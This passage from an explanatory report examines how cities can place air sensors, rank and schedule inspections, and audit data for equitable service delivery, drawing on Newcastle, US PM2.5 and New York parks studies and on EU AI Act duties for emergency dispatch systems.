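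The researchers designed separate networks for all residents, children under 16, people over 65, and workers at their workplaces. Workers cluster in the city center, so 25 sensors could give them 62 percent coverage, while the same number could give residents only 39 percent. Each extra sensor added less coverage than the one before. Ten sensors gave each of the three residential groups 22 to 25 percent coverage, and 55 sensors gave them 53 to 55 percent.

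A second algorithm searched for compromises between the four groups and produced 200 networks of 55 sensors. None gave all four groups more than 50 percent coverage, and only 77 gave all of them at least 45 percent. Shifting a network from older people toward workers lowered older people's coverage from 53 to 39 percent and raised workers' coverage by 37 percentage points. Workers gained more than older people lost, so the total favors workers, but a network built around workplaces can miss retired people, carers and people too ill to work, some of whom are especially vulnerable to dirty air.

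Newcastle's actual air sensors stood in 55 of the census areas, mostly in the center. All 200 of the algorithm's designs covered residents, children and older people better than the actual network did, and some also covered workers better. By this measure, the city could have improved coverage for every group without buying more sensors. However, the algorithm did not account for pollution sources or where sensors can safely go, both of which affect real networks. It also left out income and ethnicity.

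The results depend heavily on the chosen distance. When Robinson, Franklin and Roberts shortened it from 500 meters to 100, ten sensors placed for older people gave that group only 4 percent coverage. The shorter distance is closer to the range within which a reading is accurate.

In *A spatial decision support framework for equitable sensor network distribution*, Zied Abozied, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used interviews and feedback from decision-makers to turn this approach into a proof-of-concept tool. In slides by Zied (2023), a planner submits a query, chooses one of the resulting networks and then changes it by hand, which is important because the planner may know, for example, that a proposed site has no power supply.

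### Weighing pollution against race or income

An air-monitoring network has to detect pollution as well as cover people, and the two aims can require different sites. Kelp, Fargiano and colleagues (2023), in *Data‐Driven Placement of PM2.5 Air Quality Sensors in the United States*, tried to balance them in St. Louis, Houston, Buffalo and Boston.

They started with daily PM2.5 estimates for each square kilometer over about 11 years. Their algorithm splits these into patterns that last from about a week to the whole period, then picks the squares where pollution varies most. To bring in race or income, they changed the score for each site:

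score = strength of pollution signal − γ × social penalty

The penalty steers sensors toward neighborhoods with more nonwhite or low-income residents, and γ sets its weight. When γ = 0, sensor placement depends only on pollution.

In St. Louis, the pollution-only network had many sensors far from downtown, because farm emissions contribute to winter haze across the region. Adding race moved sensors to East St. Louis, a mostly Black area near the steelworks in Granite City. Adding income moved them to Jennings and Ferguson, low-income and historically Black suburbs. Average long-term pollution at the chosen sites differed little between the three networks, by at most 0.25 µg/m³ at comparable points in their distributions.

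The method worked less well elsewhere. In Buffalo, neither penalty moved sensors to the neighborhoods north of downtown where many nonwhite and low-income people live. In Boston, adding race moved sensors to South Boston, which had the highest nonwhite share, and away from Lowell, Lawrence and Brockton, which also have large nonwhite populations. A rule meant to help a group can favor the place where the group is most concentrated and neglect its members elsewhere. Using income often reached more nonwhite neighborhoods than using race did, although in three of the cities it also put some sensors in the wealthiest neighborhoods.

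Kelp and colleagues chose γ by inspecting the maps, so another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different network. Their networks are also far larger than the existing ones. They proposed 250 sensors for St. Louis, which had 30 official and PurpleAir monitors, and 150 for Buffalo, which had nine. The pollution estimates came partly from existing monitors, so errors in poorly monitored areas could affect where the algorithm places new ones.

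### Ranking cases by when they probably began

Better sensor placement does not help with problems that a city learns about from residents' reports. But an agency that has estimated its reporting delays can use those estimates to decide which cases to inspect first.

Suppose residents take an average of 3 days to report tree damage in district A and 12 days in district B. An inspector has time for one more visit and must choose between a five-day-old report from A and one that arrived today from B. Ranking by report date puts A first. But the damage probably began about 8 days ago in A and about 12 days ago in B, so ranking by estimated start date puts B first.

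This rule costs little, but it gives every report from B the same nine-day head start, even if someone there called within an hour. The New York delay estimates worked well for comparing groups of incidents but poorly for dating individual ones. Ranking by age also makes sense only among similarly dangerous cases, since a branch about to fall should be handled before an older root problem.

Changing the official inspection order may also have less effect than planners expect. Liu and Garg found that about 30 percent of the hazards New York's parks department inspected were inspected after one that residents had reported more recently.

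### Sending more crews to slow-reporting areas

An agency can also offset slow reporting with faster inspections. In Liu and Garg's basic queueing model, an agency can promise to inspect at least 90 percent of the cases it accepts within

promised days = 2.3 / (inspections per day − accepted reports per day)

The promised time depends on spare capacity, so a small change in staffing can make a large difference. With 10 reports a day, the promised time is 4.6 days at 10.5 inspections a day and 2.3 days at 11.

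If A and B each produce 10 reports a day, the agency could aim for the same total of 15 days in both, adding the average reporting delay to the promised response time. It would promise a response within 12 days in A and 3 days in B, which would take 10.2 inspections a day in A and 10.8 in B. B would need about 6 percent more inspections than A to make up for a nine-day difference in reporting delay.

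This doesn't work for problems that people report very slowly. For some root and sidewalk problems, the estimated reporting delay is about 110 days longer in Queens than in Manhattan, and no inspection can be fast enough to close that gap. The formula also requires more inspections than accepted reports, but New York doesn't have the capacity to inspect many of the requests it gets.

### Equity and efficiency in New York's parks department

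To deal with such shortages, Liu and Garg simulated the department's inspections using 75,076 requests from 2019. They kept the actual number of inspections on each day but changed how the department divided them between boroughs, which types of problem came first, and which requests it dropped. The cost of a type of problem in a borough was

cost = priority × (share inspected × median delay + share not inspected × 100 days)

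They measured efficiency by the total cost of all requests. For equity, they took the difference in cost per request between the worst- and best-served boroughs for each type of problem, then added up the gaps. The table shows the results as a percentage of the department's actual 2019 figures, so lower is better.

| Simulated policy | Total cost | Gap between boroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 80.0% | 82.5% |
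| Balanced | 80.8% | 44.7% |
| Most equitable | 90.2% | 42.6% |

Compared with the most efficient policy, the most equitable one narrows the gap by 48 percent but costs 13 percent more. The balanced policy narrows it by 46 percent and costs only 1 percent more.

Liu and Garg then tested the same policies on data from 2021 and 2022. All three beat the department's actual results on both measures in both years, but their ranking changed. In 2021, the policy designed for equity had a lower total cost than the one designed for efficiency. The policies' advantage over past practice is therefore more reliable than the exact trade-off between them. All of these results come from simulations, however, and real inspectors may not follow a policy as closely as simulated ones do.

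A single citywide team lowered the cost by about 5 percent compared with the most efficient borough-based policy. The simulation did not include the extra travel time, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. With 25 percent more inspections, the conflict between equity and efficiency became much smaller in absolute terms.

The simulation measures waiting time from when someone reports a problem, which affects who seems to need help. The balanced policy raises Manhattan's share of inspections from 7.2 to 9.1 percent and lowers Queens' share from 39.6 to 38.6 percent, although estimated reporting delays are about twice as long in Queens. Measuring from when the damage occurs could change how inspections are divided.

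### Inspecting without waiting for reports

Unlike faster crews or a new ranking, scheduled inspections can help with problems that nobody reports, because inspectors find problems whether or not residents call.

People are slow to report root problems. If New York inspected every street tree once a year and kept responding to reports, the average time before the city learns of these problems would fall from 221 to about 113 days in Queens and from 111 to 79 days in Manhattan. The gap between the boroughs would shrink from 110 to 34 days. These estimates assume that people report at a steady rate and inspectors miss nothing. Annual inspections suit long-lasting problems that attract little attention, but would hardly shorten the delay for hazards, which people already report within a few days.

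Inspectors would, however, spend much of their time on healthy trees. An agency could instead inspect a random sample of streets, which would also show how many problems go unreported in each neighborhood. If it sent inspectors only where past records predicted problems, it could recreate the feedback loop seen in police patrols, so every area should have some chance of a visit.

### An audit from data source to service

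A city can combine these methods with those from the earlier sections in an audit that follows the data from collection to service delivery.

| Step | Question | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Which records affect where the service goes? | Reading dispatch rules, interviewing staff |
| 2. Coverage | Whom does the source record? | Distance to sensors, devices per resident, voter rolls |
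| 3. Need | How many problems exist, including unrecorded ones? | Scheduled inspections, victim surveys, duplicate reports |
| 4. Allocation | How would the service change if it followed need? | Repeating the allocation with both sets of figures, simulating feedback loops |
| 5. Service | How long do people wait from the start of the problem? | Adding reporting delays to response times |
| 6. Remedy | Did a change improve the service? | Staggered rollouts, comparisons with unchanged areas in the same season |

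In the earlier example, 40 repair crews were split 30 to 10 between two districts with equal need. Step 1 confirms that the city assigns crews by number of reports, and step 2 shows that one district produces three times as many reports as the other. Only the inspections in step 3 show that each district has 100 faults, so in step 4 each gets 20 crews.

The order of the steps can save work. For example, a city whose crews inspect every street on a fixed schedule can skip from step 1 to step 5. Any city should choose its standard of fairness, such as equal repairs per resident or per fault, before step 4.

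Each method answers only some of these questions. For example, Haskell-Craig and colleagues' distances to air monitors and the Urban Institute's comparison of records with census data are useful only for step 2.

### Legal duties for emergency dispatch

Some European cities will have to do part of this work by law. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they rank emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatch. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes the relevant list.

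The law puts the main data duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data with "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom an agency will use the system. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the agency will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

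The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

If a provider tests a system on a representative sample of emergency calls, the data may suit the people who call but contain nothing about those who don't. It is less clear whether the law requires the provider to look for people missing from the data.

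The category is also narrow. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists as high-risk a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency and one that recommends where to send staff during a wildfire. It excludes general disaster forecasting. It also exempts a system that helps prepare decisions about where to position firefighters in advance, if human analysts and a commander review the results. Software that chooses where ambulances wait could therefore be high-risk or exempt, depending on how much it influences the decision. Pothole repairs and bus planning fall outside the category because they are not emergency dispatch. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still open for comment in May.

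Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, according to the legal summary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. This assessment could cover the later steps of the audit because it concerns a system's effects as well as its data.

Auditors often need to know people's ethnicity or health to detect bias, but European privacy law restricts such data. The 2026 regulation lets providers and users of AI systems process it for this purpose under strict conditions. They must show that other data, including anonymous data, would not work, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Agencies that only use a system may do this but don't have to. The regulation specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

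### The surveillance objection

Filling gaps in data can mean watching people more closely, including those whom the police already watch most. Robinson, Franklin and Roberts point to predictive policing, where only some groups have the privilege of being invisible. In Chicago, for example, gunshot sensors led police to send officers more often to disproportionately Black and Latino districts. Residents of such places may reasonably prefer to be missing from some datasets.

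One reply is that a city can sense places instead of people. Robinson, Franklin and Roberts distinguish monitoring, which produces data for people, from surveillance, which collects data about them. An air sensor can provide evidence that a neighborhood's air is dirty without identifying anyone. They argue that treating every sensor as surveillance makes it harder to expose such injustices, but they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. Noise sensors can protect residents' health or help police control a contested area, and some city platforms combine air sensors with devices that count pedestrians. A city would need to limit how it uses the data as well as what it measures.

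Another reply is aggregation, or publishing totals for groups or areas instead of individual records. This makes it harder to follow a particular person, but it doesn't protect a neighborhood from extra patrols, because police can act on a district's total without knowing any names. Removing small counts before publication can also recreate the data gap the city wanted to fill.

Residents can also collect the data themselves. *Community-Engaged Use of Low-Cost Sensors to Assess the Spatial Distribution of PM2.5* (Masri, Cox and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in Santa Ana, California, in which volunteers carried about two dozen air sensors and recorded roughly 183 hours of readings. Some of the researchers belonged to a neighborhood association. The volunteers also carried GPS trackers, so the project recorded where they went, but they had chosen to take part.

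Consent is harder to obtain for fixed devices because a camera or microphone records everyone who passes, including visitors and residents who opposed it, even if the neighborhood voted in favor. Where residents object, a city can sometimes collect the missing data without a permanent device, for example by inspecting streets on a schedule or surveying households about their travel.
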